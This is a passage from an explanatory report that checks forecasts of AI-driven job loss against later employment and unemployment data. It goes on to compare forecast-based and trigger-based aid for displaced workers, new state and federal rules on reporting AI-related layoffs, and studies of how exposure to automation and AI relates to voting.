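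A more basic problem is that the OECD published its estimates in 2018, when six of the seven years in the test had already passed, even though the survey took place in 2012. Knowing what had happened in those years could have affected the estimates even if the researchers didn't deliberately use that knowledge. If their method had put computing professionals at the top of the risk list, they would probably have looked for a mistake. The OECD also made no comparison with earlier growth, so we can't tell how much of the gap would have appeared if old trends had continued.

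The same study shows that a forecast can correctly predict which occupations will grow slowly without predicting which workers will struggle to find jobs. In 2012, 74% of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, so slow growth there should have hurt them most. Their employment rate held up about as well as that of other groups, mainly because there were fewer of them. Their share of the working-age population fell by four percentage points as older people retired and younger people stayed in school longer. To predict unemployment, a forecaster needs to know how many people will be looking for each kind of work, as well as how many jobs there will be.

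### A check that includes the first years of generative AI

The most recent review, *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), is a Chicago Fed working paper covering 2019 to 2024. It sorted 70 occupations by Frey and Osborne's probabilities. Average employment fell by 3% in the high-risk group and 6% in the moderate-risk group, and rose by 8% in the low-risk group. These results depend heavily on the averaging method.

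The high-risk average includes fashion models, who numbered fewer than 3,000 in the United States in 2019 and whose employment rose by 131%. Without them, the high-risk group's average is about −6%, the same as the moderate group's. The share of occupations that shrank was also similar across the groups, at 58% in the high-risk group, 61% in the moderate group and 50% in the low-risk group. The scores thus seem to have been better at predicting which occupations would grow a lot, such as supervisors of firefighters, than which would shrink.

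The 70 occupations aren't typical of the economy, because Broady and colleagues took them from the highest and lowest scorers on Microsoft's measure of how people use Copilot. This selection lets us compare forecasts from two periods. From 2019 to 2024, total employment rose by 4% in the occupations with the highest Copilot scores and fell by about 1% in those with the lowest. A simple displacement forecast would predict the opposite, but most of those five years came before employers used generative AI widely, and the pandemic hit manual work harder.

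Some occupations score high on both measures, including telemarketers, switchboard operators and brokerage clerks. Among the 36 high-risk occupations, the median change was −7% for the 15 with high Copilot scores and −2% for the 21 with low ones. The Copilot scores come from 2024, so nobody could have used them to make a forecast in 2019, but this small difference fits Coelli and Borland's finding that routine office work grew slowest. In 2013, predicting disruption in clerical work would have been more accurate than predicting it across the whole high-risk list.

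### Combining the scores to explain unemployment

All these tests use employment, which can rise while many people in an occupation lose their jobs, since firms may replace them with others. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, used unemployment directly. They took monthly records of people receiving unemployment insurance from 2010 to 2020, by state and by broad group of occupations, and calculated:

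unemployment risk = benefit recipients ÷ (benefit recipients + employed workers)

If 500 former office clerks in a state receive unemployment benefits and 9,500 clerks have jobs, the unemployment risk for clerks there is 5%. Across states and occupations, the correlation between this risk and an occupation's share of employment was only −0.13. In Nebraska, the risk for computer and mathematical workers tended to rise with their share of jobs. Tests based on job growth may therefore miss some of the harm forecasters care about.

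They then tried to explain unemployment risk with twelve published scores, including those of Frey and Osborne, Webb, Felten and colleagues, and Eloundou and colleagues. The scores agreed little with one another, and one typically explained about 7% of the variation in another. No score predicted unemployment risk well on its own. The best, a 2016 revision of Frey and Osborne's method by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, explained 10.7% of the variation in unemployment risk, and Frey and Osborne's own scores explained 0.1%.

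Combining the scores worked much better. The researchers did this with LASSO, a form of regression that weights each score and can set an unhelpful score's weight to zero.

| Information used | Variation in unemployment risk explained |
|---|---|
| Best single score | 10.7% |
| All twelve scores | 29.8% |
| Skills, education, state, year and month | 57.4% |
| All of the above | 75.5% |

The last two rows give the fairest measure of what the scores add, which is 18.1 percentage points. Frank and colleagues interpret this as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment, though they acknowledge their study can't establish cause. The result is good evidence against relying on a single index, since each one seems to measure something the others don't.

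The weights are hard to interpret causally, because if exposure to AI raised unemployment, higher scores should go with higher risk. In the twelve-score model, the language-model scores, the Felten scores and an index of suitability for machine learning all have negative weights, so occupations they rate as more exposed had lower unemployment risk after accounting for the other scores. Frey and Osborne's scores also have a negative weight in the full model. The positive weights are mainly on computer use, robots and the Arntz scores.

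The language-model scores raise another problem because they describe software from 2023. Language models can't have put anyone out of work in 2012, so if the scores help to explain unemployment that year, they must reflect some other feature of the jobs. The data cover only about two dozen broad groups of occupations, and some, such as construction, have high unemployment in most years. A regression that combines twelve scores can come close to reproducing each group's usual level of unemployment, whatever the scores were meant to measure.

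The researchers tested their model on data that hadn't been used to fit it. They divided the observations into ten parts, fitted the model on nine, predicted the tenth, and repeated this with different divisions. But the held-out observations came from the same eleven years as the others. It is easy to predict construction unemployment in Ohio for June 2014 with a model fitted on data that include May and July. Forecasting is much harder because it means predicting years for which there are no data, possibly after a change in technology.

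There is some evidence that the relationships don't last. Computer use became a stronger predictor of unemployment risk until 2016, then a weaker one, and by 2020 more computer use went with lower risk, perhaps because people could work from home. Performance also varied by place, with Webb's patent scores working best in California. A proper forecast test would fit the weights on data up to 2015, using only scores that existed then, and use the same weights to predict 2016 to 2019. It would then compare the errors with those from assuming each occupation's risk stays at its 2015 level. Few of the twelve scores would qualify, because most of them came out after 2015.

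### Forecasts for places

Forecasters began to name places in the late 2010s. *Small cities face greater impact from automation* predicted that production-line robots and other machines would affect small cities more than large ones. Brookings' January 2019 study ranked Kokomo and Hickory among the most exposed places. In Britain, *Cities Outlook 2018*, from the think tank Centre for Cities, listed Mansfield and Sunderland among the places with the largest shares of jobs likely to disappear by 2030, and Oxford and Cambridge among those with the smallest. A 2018 OECD report on regional economies estimated that the share of jobs at high risk ranged from about 4% around Oslo to almost 40% in western Slovakia.

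No published study appears to have checked any of these lists against later local employment. The closest is the OECD's 2021 review, which also compared whole countries. Countries with a larger share of jobs at risk in 2012 did not have slower employment growth by 2019, even after the OECD allowed for differences in wealth, taxes and labor market rules. Slovakia had the largest share at risk (34.6%), and employment in its occupations grew slightly faster than the average for the 21 countries. Norway had the smallest share (6.5%), and employment there grew more slowly than average.

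The OECD suggests that automation may have raised productivity, which lowered prices and brought in more business. Productivity did tend to grow faster in the countries at higher risk, and those that added the most robots did not have slower job growth. But a country-level test would probably have missed the effect even if the forecast for occupations had been exactly right. Suppose 60% of one country's jobs are in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 40% of another's. If the two halves grow by 6% and 18% everywhere, the calculation is:

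- **Country with more risk:** (0.60 × 6%) + (0.40 × 18%) = 10.8%
- **Country with less risk:** (0.40 × 6%) + (0.60 × 18%) = 13.2%

The gap is 2.4 percentage points. Actual employment growth ranged from 3.3% in Finland to 23.5% in Ireland, mostly for reasons unrelated to automation, such as recovery from the financial crisis. With that much variation and only 21 countries, a difference of two or three points would be very hard to detect.

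The problem is worse for cities because their job mixes are more alike. In Coelli and Borland's results, a probability of 1 rather than 0 went with 6.6 points less growth. A city with an average probability of 0.65 should then grow about 0.7 points less over five years than a city with an average of 0.55. In a city with 500,000 jobs, that is about 3,300 jobs. Controlling for routine work reduces the difference to about 1,300 jobs, which one employer could hide by opening or closing an office.

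Data from US states support the forecasts slightly better. When Frank and colleagues added all twelve scores to their model of state unemployment rates, the share of variation it explained rose by about a sixth. The same caution applies, because this model was also fitted to data from 2010 to 2020. The improvement also required all twelve scores together, whereas most maps from that period used only one.

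The pandemic makes it harder to check the 2019 maps against what happened. Between 2019 and 2020, employment fell by 9.5% in the occupations that Broady and colleagues list as having the lowest Copilot scores, which are mostly manual, and by 4.2% in those with the highest. Many office workers could keep working from home, so a comparison that stopped in 2020 or 2021 would wrongly suggest that robots had cut employment in places with a lot of manual work.

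San Jose was among the safest large areas on Brookings' January 2019 map but ranked first for exposure on its later 2019 map, which covered AI alone, so one map or the other would fit most outcomes. If two maps rank places in exactly opposite orders, a correlation of −0.3 with job growth for one means +0.3 for the other. Someone could wait for the results and then cite whichever map fits. A forecaster can prevent this by stating in advance which technology the map covers, which employment figure it should predict and by when.

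With those choices fixed, a researcher could run the missing test using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment data for metropolitan areas. The test would compare the January 2019 ranking with job growth from 2019 to 2025, then check how well a simple rule based on growth from 2009 to 2019 predicts the same outcome. The second comparison matters a great deal for factory towns, because many had been losing factory jobs for decades and a map that named them could score well just because the decline continued. The test should also include the employment rate, since places exposed to Chinese imports regained jobs, but the original workers did not return to similar work.

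### Why the map reversed

Kokomo went from the top of the 2019 map to near the bottom of the 2026 one, and San Jose moved the other way. Their economies didn't change nearly enough to explain this. In the earlier two-town example, switching from robot scores to language-model scores turned a lead of 0.19 for Town B, which has many machine jobs, into a lead of 0.21 for Town A. If 5% of Town B's jobs moved from machine operation to care, a large change for a few years, its robot score would fall by only 0.03.

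Frey and Osborne thought that creative and social work would resist automation, so they gave writers and authors a 3.8% probability of automation, editors 5.5% and public relations specialists 18%. All three are now among the occupations with the highest Copilot scores. They gave roofers 90% and dishwashers 77%, but both have Copilot scores close to zero.

Creative and social tasks turned out to be much easier for AI than the experts of 2013 expected. In research that Broady and colleagues cite, people found jokes by ChatGPT 3.5, an early model, at least as funny as jokes by other people. Several language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for humans. These tests are very different from negotiating a contract or comforting a patient, but the experts would have changed their labels if they had had this kind of evidence.

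More detailed local data wouldn't have helped. A forecaster in 2017 with a perfect record of every job in Kokomo and San Jose would still have rated Kokomo at higher risk, because the error was in the assumed order in which machines would learn different kinds of work. Comparing an old map with a new one therefore doesn't show which was right about local jobs. Robots may have displaced workers in Kokomo since 2019, as the first map implied, and San Jose may yet avoid the losses shown on the second.

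The current maps depend on a similar assumption, that language models will keep improving faster than robots. Robots have improved too. Broady and colleagues describe a version of Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, that uses a single AI model to walk and grasp, and recovers after dropping an object without separate training for each task. If such machines become cheap enough for warehouses and building sites, the next maps could again show high exposure in places like Kokomo.

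## Choosing adaptation policy when the forecast is uncertain

Nobody knows how accurate the maps of future AI disruption are, but governments have to decide whom to help, when and how. Economists can more easily say who would suffer most from losing a job than who will lose one, because they have studied layoffs for decades.

### Who would struggle most after a layoff

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) explains the adaptive capacity index that Manning and colleagues mapped in January 2026. The index scores 356 occupations, which employ about 96% of US workers, on savings, transferable skills, local job density and age. Savings include investments but not homes, cars or businesses, and unsecured debts are subtracted. The age measure is the share of workers aged 55 or over.

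The researchers express each measurement in standard deviations from the average and combine them with equal weights:

capacity = (savings + skills + density − share aged 55 or over) ÷ 4

They then rank the results from 0 to 100. Secretaries score 14, so the average secretary is better placed than only 14% of US workers.

Research on earlier layoffs gives some support for each part. After the 2007–2009 recession, for example, displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were about 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44. Savings mostly let people search for longer and keep paying their bills, and have little effect on the wage they eventually get.

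Averaging the four parts hides differences that matter for policy. An occupation two standard deviations above average in savings and two above in its share of older workers scores zero, the same as an average occupation. Its workers could pay their bills for a year but might never find another job, so help finding work would do more for them than extra cash.

The skills measure has a weakness too. It is a weighted average of how similar a worker's skills are to those that other occupations need:

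transferability = Σ (jobs × similarity × (1 + projected growth)) ÷ Σ (jobs × (1 + projected growth))

Suppose a clerk could enter two occupations with a million jobs each. One has a similarity of 0.9 and is projected to shrink by 10%, while the other has a similarity of 0.6 and is projected to grow by 10%. The clerk's score is 0.735, only slightly below the 0.75 it would be if neither occupation grew or shrank. A clerk can therefore score well by having skills that suit other clerical jobs, even if AI threatens those jobs too.

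Manning and Aguirre combine the index with the 2023 exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues to find the workers most at risk. They count workers as vulnerable if their occupation is in the top quarter for exposure (at least 46%) and the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. The table shows some of the highly exposed occupations.

| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
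| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 50% | 15 | 157,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Insurance sales agents | 53% | 24 | 469,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |

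Payroll clerks and financial analysts are equally exposed but near opposite ends of the adaptive capacity index. Across all occupations, exposure and adaptive capacity have a correlation of 0.50, mostly because exposed workers tend to have more savings. Of the 37.1 million highly exposed workers, 6.1 million are in the vulnerable group, compared with about 9 million if exposure and adaptive capacity were unrelated.

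Those 6.1 million people work in ten occupations. Three of the ten, with 3.8 million workers, score 22 to 24, just under the cutoff of 25. A small change in method could therefore remove more than half of the workers from the group. The abstract of Manning and Aguirre's book version gives 3.3 million vulnerable workers. A government could reasonably use the index to decide that secretaries need more help than analysts, but it should not make a secretary eligible for aid and a receptionist ineligible because their scores differ by a few points.

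The index may also make some groups look safer than they are. It treats only older age as a disadvantage, but the early payroll evidence shows losses among people in their early twenties. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that a bad start can lower earnings for years, but they consider the evidence on older workers more established. They also cite conflicting research on education. One study found that displaced workers with bachelor's degrees lost 20% of their wages, while those who had not finished high school lost 3%. Another found smaller losses among the more educated.

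### Why this map differs from an exposure map

San Jose ranks first on most recent maps of exposure, but only 2.9% of its workers are in the vulnerable group, compared with 3.9% in the average metropolitan area. Seattle (3.1%) and San Francisco (3.4%) are also below average. Software developers raise a city's exposure score but don't count as vulnerable, so state capitals and college towns, which have many clerical workers, have the largest shares of vulnerable workers.

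The differences between places are small, however. In 90% of the 927 areas studied, the vulnerable share is between 3.1% and 5.2%. Suppose a government sent all its aid to the most vulnerable areas, covering 5% of metropolitan jobs. Even if every one of those areas had the highest share found anywhere, 6.9%, the aid would miss more than 91% of the country's vulnerable metropolitan workers.

Big cities also have far more vulnerable workers. If 6.9% of workers are vulnerable in a town with 20,000 jobs, that is 1,380 people, whereas 3.4% in a metropolitan area with 3 million jobs is 102,000.

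The map probably understates how much worse off the small towns are. The index includes job density, but only as a national average for each occupation. A secretary in Laramie, Wyoming, therefore gets the same score as one in Chicago, although Chicago has many more employers. Someone planning aid for a particular town could improve on the map by using that town's job density and the ages of its workers.

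### Paying by forecast or on a trigger

A government can send money to places that are forecast to lose jobs before the losses happen, or it can wait for a set signal, such as a rise in local unemployment claims. Lund and colleagues argue that policy built around several scenarios, with a clear trigger for each response, handles forecasting errors better than policy tied to one forecast. How much better depends on the forecast's accuracy and the harm caused by waiting.

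Suppose AI will hit 20 of a country's 100 local areas hard. An index picks 20 areas to fund in advance, and six of its picks are right. A trigger based on unemployment claims responds six months after the losses begin. It catches 16 of the 20 hard-hit areas but also goes off in eight areas where AI did little harm.

| | Index | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Areas funded | 20 | 24 |
| Funded areas that are hit | 6 | 16 |
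| Funded areas that are not hit | 14 | 8 |
| Hit areas that get nothing | 14 | 4 |
| Share of money going to hit areas | 30% | 67% |
| When aid arrives | Before the losses | Six months after they begin |

Picking 20 areas at random would find four of the hit areas on average, so this index is only slightly better than chance. Its success rate is hypothetical, because no published study has measured it for real places.

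The trigger reaches more of the right areas, but late aid is worth less. If it keeps a fraction v of the value it would have had on time, the trigger does as much good as helping 16 × v areas early. It beats the index if:

16 × v > 6, or v > 0.375

The trigger plan is better unless a six-month delay destroys more than 62% of the aid's value. If both plans have the same total budget, the trigger plan's money must cover 24 areas instead of 20, so it is better only if the delay destroys less than 55% of the value.

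The same calculation shows how accurate an index must be to match the trigger. If late aid keeps half its value, the trigger does as much good as helping eight areas early, so eight of the index's 20 picks, or 40%, must be correct. If late aid keeps 90% of its value, 72% must be correct. Cash for a laid-off worker probably keeps most of its value after six months, although a family without savings may have missed rent by then. A new college course that takes three years to set up would lose much more of its value.

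Governments can reduce the delay without relying on a forecast by preparing every area in advance. Suppose full aid for an area costs $10 million, and preparing to deliver it costs $200,000, which covers planning courses, signing agreements with colleges and setting up an application form. Preparing all 100 areas would cost $20 million. In this example, governments that use the index to allocate full aid spend $140 million on areas that turn out not to need it.

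### Choosing the trigger

Unemployment claims are an obvious candidate for a trigger because states count them every week. California already sorts its claims by exposure to AI, and the California Employers Association (2026) notes that the state's employment department had to use those claims to publish a dashboard of AI's effects. A trigger for general aid wouldn't need to depend on proof that AI caused a rise in claims, since people who have lost their jobs need help whatever the cause.

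Small areas would have many false alarms. Suppose aid starts when a month's claims are more than 20% above normal. In an area that normally has 200 claims a month, random variation alone would trigger aid in less than 1% of months. In an area that normally has 20, it would do so in about 16% of months, or roughly twice a year. Using three-month totals would reduce the false alarm rate to about 6%, but aid would start later.

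Claims also leave out most people who never got a first job or have stopped looking for work. A second trigger based on the employment rate or the number of young people hired would capture more of this harm, but reliable local figures can take a year to appear.

If any local rise in unemployment claims triggers aid, an ordinary recession will trigger it everywhere, but if claims must rise faster than the national average, a shock that hits every city equally won't trigger any. A government could use a different test for each kind of aid. It could extend unemployment benefits after a small local rise in claims, since people need them in any recession, and fund the rebuilding of a local economy only after a larger rise relative to the national average.

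### What has helped displaced workers

The United States has tried a version of triggered aid in Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Participants in the standard program must take job training, and they receive extended unemployment benefits, according to the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. The Labor Department stopped approving new groups of workers in July 2022, when the program's legal authority lapsed.

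Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, studied 20 years of the program's results. Applications went almost at random to investigators, some of whom approved more than others, so Hyman could compare similar workers who got different decisions. Over ten years, approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total, although their yearly advantage had faded by the end. Retraining can therefore help, at least for workers whose jobs went overseas.

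The method also exposes a problem with tying aid to the cause of a layoff. Whether some workers got help depended on which investigator handled their file. Deciding whether AI caused a layoff would probably be harder than deciding whether imports did, because an insurer might adopt an AI tool, lose a large client and close an office in the same year.

Workers aged 50 or over could instead get wage insurance, which pays up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. If a payroll clerk who earned $44,000 takes a job at $36,000, the clerk receives up to $4,000 a year, half of the $8,000 difference. Payments start only when the worker finds a job, and they don't require training.

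Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, tested the policy by comparing workers just over and just under the age limit of 50, who should otherwise be much alike. Eligible workers were more likely to have a job in the short run and earned more in total over the long run, mainly because they spent less time out of work. The researchers also found that the program paid for itself even under conservative assumptions.

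NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* raises the concern that the payments could push people into poor jobs and leave them with low wages once the money stops. The higher long-run earnings suggest that this wasn't the usual result. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) found that wage insurance and the program's training may have similar long-run effects in Virginia. That makes wage insurance attractive for a 58-year-old secretary, who would have few working years left to benefit from a long course.

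These results come from workers around age 50 who lost their jobs to trade while most other employers kept hiring. Wage insurance can make a lower-paid job acceptable, but it can't help someone who finds no job. If AI displaced clerks everywhere at once, the payments might mostly help some clerks get jobs ahead of others.

Sector-based training prepares people for jobs that local employers are trying to fill, and usually includes help with job hunting. The economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues reported in 2022 that, in randomized trials, several such programs raised earnings by more than a tenth, and in some cases by about a third. The programs mainly served low-wage workers and screened applicants for motivation and basic skills, so the average displaced clerk might gain less. Such programs also need employers with vacancies, which may be scarce in a town that has just lost its main office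 employer.

Governments can also try to create jobs in struggling places, for example by giving tax breaks to employers or helping small firms expand. Research by Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, suggests that a new job raises the local employment rate more in a distressed area than in a booming one, because more of the new jobs go to people who would otherwise be out of work. That is a reason to wait for signs of distress before spending heavily. San Jose may be at high risk from AI, but if unemployment is still low there, a subsidized job will often go to someone who is already employed.

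In places hit by Chinese imports, few of the new jobs went to the people who had lost the old ones. A job-creation program meant to help displaced clerks could pay employers more for hiring recently laid-off workers. It should also count how many of those workers it places.

### Reporting AI-related layoffs

If employers reported when AI caused a layoff, governments could test forecasts and direct aid with much less guesswork. Most new rules for such reporting add questions to the notices that federal and state WARN acts require large employers to file before mass layoffs.

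| Place | Status | What employers report | Covers hiring that stops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | In force since March 2025 | Whether technology or automation contributed, and which technology | No |
| Connecticut | In force since October 2026 | Whether the layoffs are related to AI or other technology | No |
| California | Signed in September 2026 | Number, occupations and location of jobs lost, functions automated and type of AI | No |
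| United States | Before Congress | Layoffs, hires, unfilled vacancies and retraining due to AI | Yes |

In New York's first year, more than 160 companies filed WARN notices, including Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and none ticked the box for "technological innovation or automation", according to HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026). The National Law Review suggests that AI may not be contributing to mass layoffs in New York, or that it may be and companies aren't reporting it.

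If 2% of filers had AI-related layoffs and reported them honestly, there would be only about a 4% chance of seeing none among 160 companies. So either fewer than about 2% of filers had such layoffs, or some didn't report them.

Public announcements suggest a much larger number. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, in which employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. A few very large announcements could account for much of this, so it doesn't mean that 21% of companies were replacing people with AI. Companies may also be more willing to mention AI to investors, who might like the idea of lower costs, than to a state labor department.

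California's law, SB 951, requires more detail. If AI or other automation caused layoffs "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must say how many jobs the technology is eliminating, in which occupations and where, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The state will publish a summary of these notices every quarter. A forecaster could compare them directly with exposure scores, since both are organized by occupation. Giella gives July 2027 as the starting date, but the enacted text names no date, and California laws usually take effect the January after they are enacted.

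The notices will still miss many job losses. The state's layoff law applies to workplaces with at least 75 employees that lay off 50 or more people within 30 days, and SB 951 leaves those thresholds and the penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. An insurer that goes from 100 claims clerks to 60 over two years by not replacing those who leave never has to file a notice. The law also covers only "industrial or commercial" facilities, which seems to exclude most government offices, the main employers of clerical workers in a state capital.

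Lawmakers considered closing part of this gap. Earlier drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) would have required employers to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, with fines of up to $500 a day. Some drafts would also have given displaced workers at larger employers the first chance at other openings there. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill over compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The final law requires only a state report on AI and hiring by January 2028.

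The cost to the state would have been modest. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026) estimated that the April draft would cost $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run. That is less than a fifth of what one wrongly funded area costs in the earlier example, although the estimate leaves out what employers would have spent.

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025, and three House members introduced a version in June 2026. Employers would have to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled for reasons substantially related to it, according to Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026). Counting unfilled vacancies would make these reports the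 most useful of the four for detecting early effects. The bill would at first cover only listed companies and federal agencies, and later some private companies, according to the Workplace Privacy Report. The reports could trigger local aid only if they also included each job's location.

Employers would still have to judge what AI had caused, and their answers might depend on the consequences. They will blame AI less often if doing so brings bad publicity, and they may blame it too often if doing so gives their former workers better benefits at no cost to the company. The reports are therefore better suited to research than to deciding whether a particular worker gets help.

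### Acting early or following the worker

Some kinds of help have to start before a trigger is met. A college may need a year to design a course and hire teachers, and students may need two more to finish it, so a program that starts when claims rise may produce its first graduates three years later. New industries take even longer to develop, and a place can suffer lasting damage in the meantime. People can also retrain more comfortably while they still earn a salary.

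However, early training also requires a forecast of which jobs will be available when the course ends. Official projections have often been wrong about individual occupations, and a clerk who spends two years training for another job that AI can do ends up worse off. Early spending makes the most sense for skills that many employers want and for courses that would be useful even if AI did little harm locally.

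In places that depend on a public employer, officials may not need an outside forecast. A state government knows, or can decide, which of its own offices will use AI to process applications and when. Illinois, for example, could tell its clerks in Springfield two years ahead, pay for their training and offer them other state jobs as they open up. A university could do the same. The towns with the highest shares of vulnerable workers often depend on employers like these, so early action may be easiest in some of the places that need it most.

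For everyone else, aid that follows the worker does not require predicting where losses will occur. Suppose that each of the 20 hit areas in the earlier example loses 2,000 jobs and each of the other 80 loses 200, for a total of 56,000. The 20 areas the index selects contain 14,800 of the displaced workers, or 26%, while the 24 areas the trigger selects contain 33,600, or 60%. A national program open to any displaced worker would reach as many people as the trigger if 60% of those eligible signed up. It would also cover remote workers, commuters, and clerks in large cities that never appear near the top of area rankings.

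In Route Fifty, Manning suggested longer and more generous unemployment insurance, along with career coaches who find out what each person needs. One worker might need better English, another to move to a different city, and a third to learn to use AI. A coach can learn this from an interview but not from an occupation score.

Aid to individuals doesn't replace a town's lost tax revenue or bring back its employers. If it helps people move away, local shops may lose even more customers. Grants that start automatically when a preset trigger is met could replace some of the local government's lost revenue while the area adjusts.

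Most of these programs also help only after someone loses a job. A 22-year-old who never gets a first office job has no previous wage to insure, and no employer files a notice about a vacancy it never advertised. Training programs and hiring subsidies would have to be open to people looking for their first job, because requiring a layoff notice would exclude the group for which the early evidence of harm is strongest.

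## Anticipating the political reaction

Job losses from AI could affect elections as well as local economies, and some forecasters now predict which places will react and which party will gain. These predictions often combine exposure, experienced loss and perceived threat, which each need separate evidence. Exposure depends on a person's occupation, and the person may be unaware of it. Experienced loss means that someone has lost a job or hours, or missed out on a first job offer, because of AI. Perceived threat is the fear of such a loss, and it may not match the person's exposure.

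### Votes after robots and Chinese imports

Researchers have studied the political effects of robots and imports much as they studied the economic effects, but with changes in a party's vote share as the outcome instead of changes in the employment rate. These estimates are also relative, so they can show a party gaining from exposure even if its vote share fell everywhere, as long as it fell less in more exposed regions.

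*The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) notes that studies of this kind generally found more exposure in areas that vote Republican. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) reviews a wider literature, including work on western Europe. That research found that import competition, offshoring and automation tended to help right-wing parties by displacing workers, and that robots in particular increased support for the far right and for economic nationalism.

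Antoniades and colleagues cite research by Wu in which workers continued to blame trade and immigration for their insecurity, even where automation contributed to it. This would help explain why nationalist parties gained, since they had policies on immigration and imports but not on robots.

Economic gains can change votes too. One study in the same review found that local windfalls from the US fracking boom raised Republican vote shares and doubled the chance that a Republican would unseat a Democrat.

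Exposed places would have to lose jobs before AI could cause the kind of political reaction that robots and imports did. In the earlier studies, exposure was a reasonable stand-in for job loss because employment fell in the places most exposed to robots and imports. Nobody has yet shown the same for generative AI. Workers exposed to AI are also more educated than the factory workers were, and most live in places with different politics.

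### Why the exposed places changed parties

After the 2018 midterm elections, Brookings' *Automation perpetuates the red-blue divide* compared congressional districts by the share of current tasks that existing technology could automate. In June 2026, Muro and colleagues at Brookings repeated the exercise for AI, comparing their county scores with the 2024 presidential vote.

| | Automation map | AI map |
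|---|---|---|
| Basis of the scores | Tasks that existing technology could automate | Tasks people use Claude for, with automation counted twice as heavily as complementary use |
| Places compared | Congressional districts | Counties |
| Election | 2018, House of Representatives | 2024, president |
| Most exposed places | 4 of 50 had Democratic members | 62 of 100 voted Democratic |

All 50 of the districts least exposed to automation had Democratic members. One of them was California's 19th, which covered much of Silicon Valley. Muro and colleagues list Santa Clara County, in the same area, among the Democratic counties that are now highly exposed to AI. Its voters supported Democrats both times, but the later scores measure exposure to a technology that does office work.

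Sorting by occupation can produce this reversal without any effect of technology on votes. In Bloom and Makridis's survey of US workers aged 25 to 65, 57% of Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of Republicans. Suppose graduates' jobs have an average AI exposure of 0.50 and other jobs 0.40, whatever the worker's party. The party averages are then:

- **Democrats:** (0.57 × 0.50) + (0.43 × 0.40) = 0.457
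- **Republicans:** (0.30 × 0.50) + (0.70 × 0.40) = 0.430

The two exposure scores are invented, but they produce averages very close to the actual ones for late 2025, 0.459 and 0.433. If the technology were robots and the scores were reversed, Republicans would have the higher average.

The survey data support this explanation. Before any adjustment, Democrats' occupations are 0.18 standard deviations more exposed than Republicans'. When Bloom and Makridis control for education, industry and personal characteristics such as age and sex, the difference falls to 0.03, which is not distinguishable from zero.

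Democratic and Republican workers see about the same threat to their jobs. When Gallup asked workers how likely technology or AI was to eliminate their job within five years, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans said it was somewhat or very likely, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Bloom and Makridis assigned independents to the last party they had named and dropped those who had never named one, so the comparison probably leaves out many swing voters.

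The two Brookings maps also exaggerate the difference between Republican and Democratic places because they highlight the extremes. On the automation map, the average Republican district had 47.5% of its tasks at risk, compared with 44.7% in the average Democratic district. Muro and colleagues acknowledge that education and other long-standing factors affect how these places vote, and don't claim that exposure to AI makes people vote Democratic.

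*A Brookings paper just accidentally explained Zohran Mamdani* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes left-wing victories in New York's June 2026 Democratic primaries partly to Manhattan's high exposure to AI. But a county's exposure score can't show how its exposed workers voted. If 15,000 of a county's 100,000 voters have exposed jobs and 62,000 people vote for one candidate, that candidate may have won all of the exposed workers' votes or none of them. The score is also based on jobs located in the county, and many people who work in Manhattan live and vote elsewhere.

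### Experiments and election results

Survey experiments can test perceived threat by telling some respondents about AI's effects on jobs and comparing their answers with other respondents' answers. Antoniades and colleagues cite experiments by Magistro and colleagues and by Borwein and colleagues, which suggest that AI makes some workers feel economically insecure. It is less clear that this insecurity changes how they vote. These experiments often ask people to imagine losing their job to AI, and Chaudoin and Mangini found that this framing can strongly affect the answers. Menon and Zhang found no systematic backlash against AI, and fear of replacement explained little about people's attitudes toward it.

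Antoniades and colleagues studied actual votes instead. They measured the growth of AI hiring in 2,715 US counties from job postings that mention AI skills:

growth in AI hiring = Σ (change in the share of an occupation's local postings that mention AI skills × occupation's share of local jobs around 2009)

They then compared this growth with the change in the presidential vote between 2020 and 2024, allowing for robots, Chinese imports, the pandemic and many other local differences. In counties where AI hiring grew by one standard deviation more, the Democratic vote share was 3.4 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. As a check, they ran the same test on 2016 to 2020, before AI use was widespread, and report no comparable effect.

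The paper gives two explanations for the result. AI hiring may have improved local economies, and voters may have rewarded President Biden's party for it. In surveys, moderates in places with more AI hiring reported less unemployment and approved more of Biden. AI jobs may also have attracted graduates, who tend to vote Democratic. The estimated Democratic gain was about five points in places where Republicans had previously won more than 70% of the vote, and about two points in Democratic strongholds, where the share of educated residents rose.

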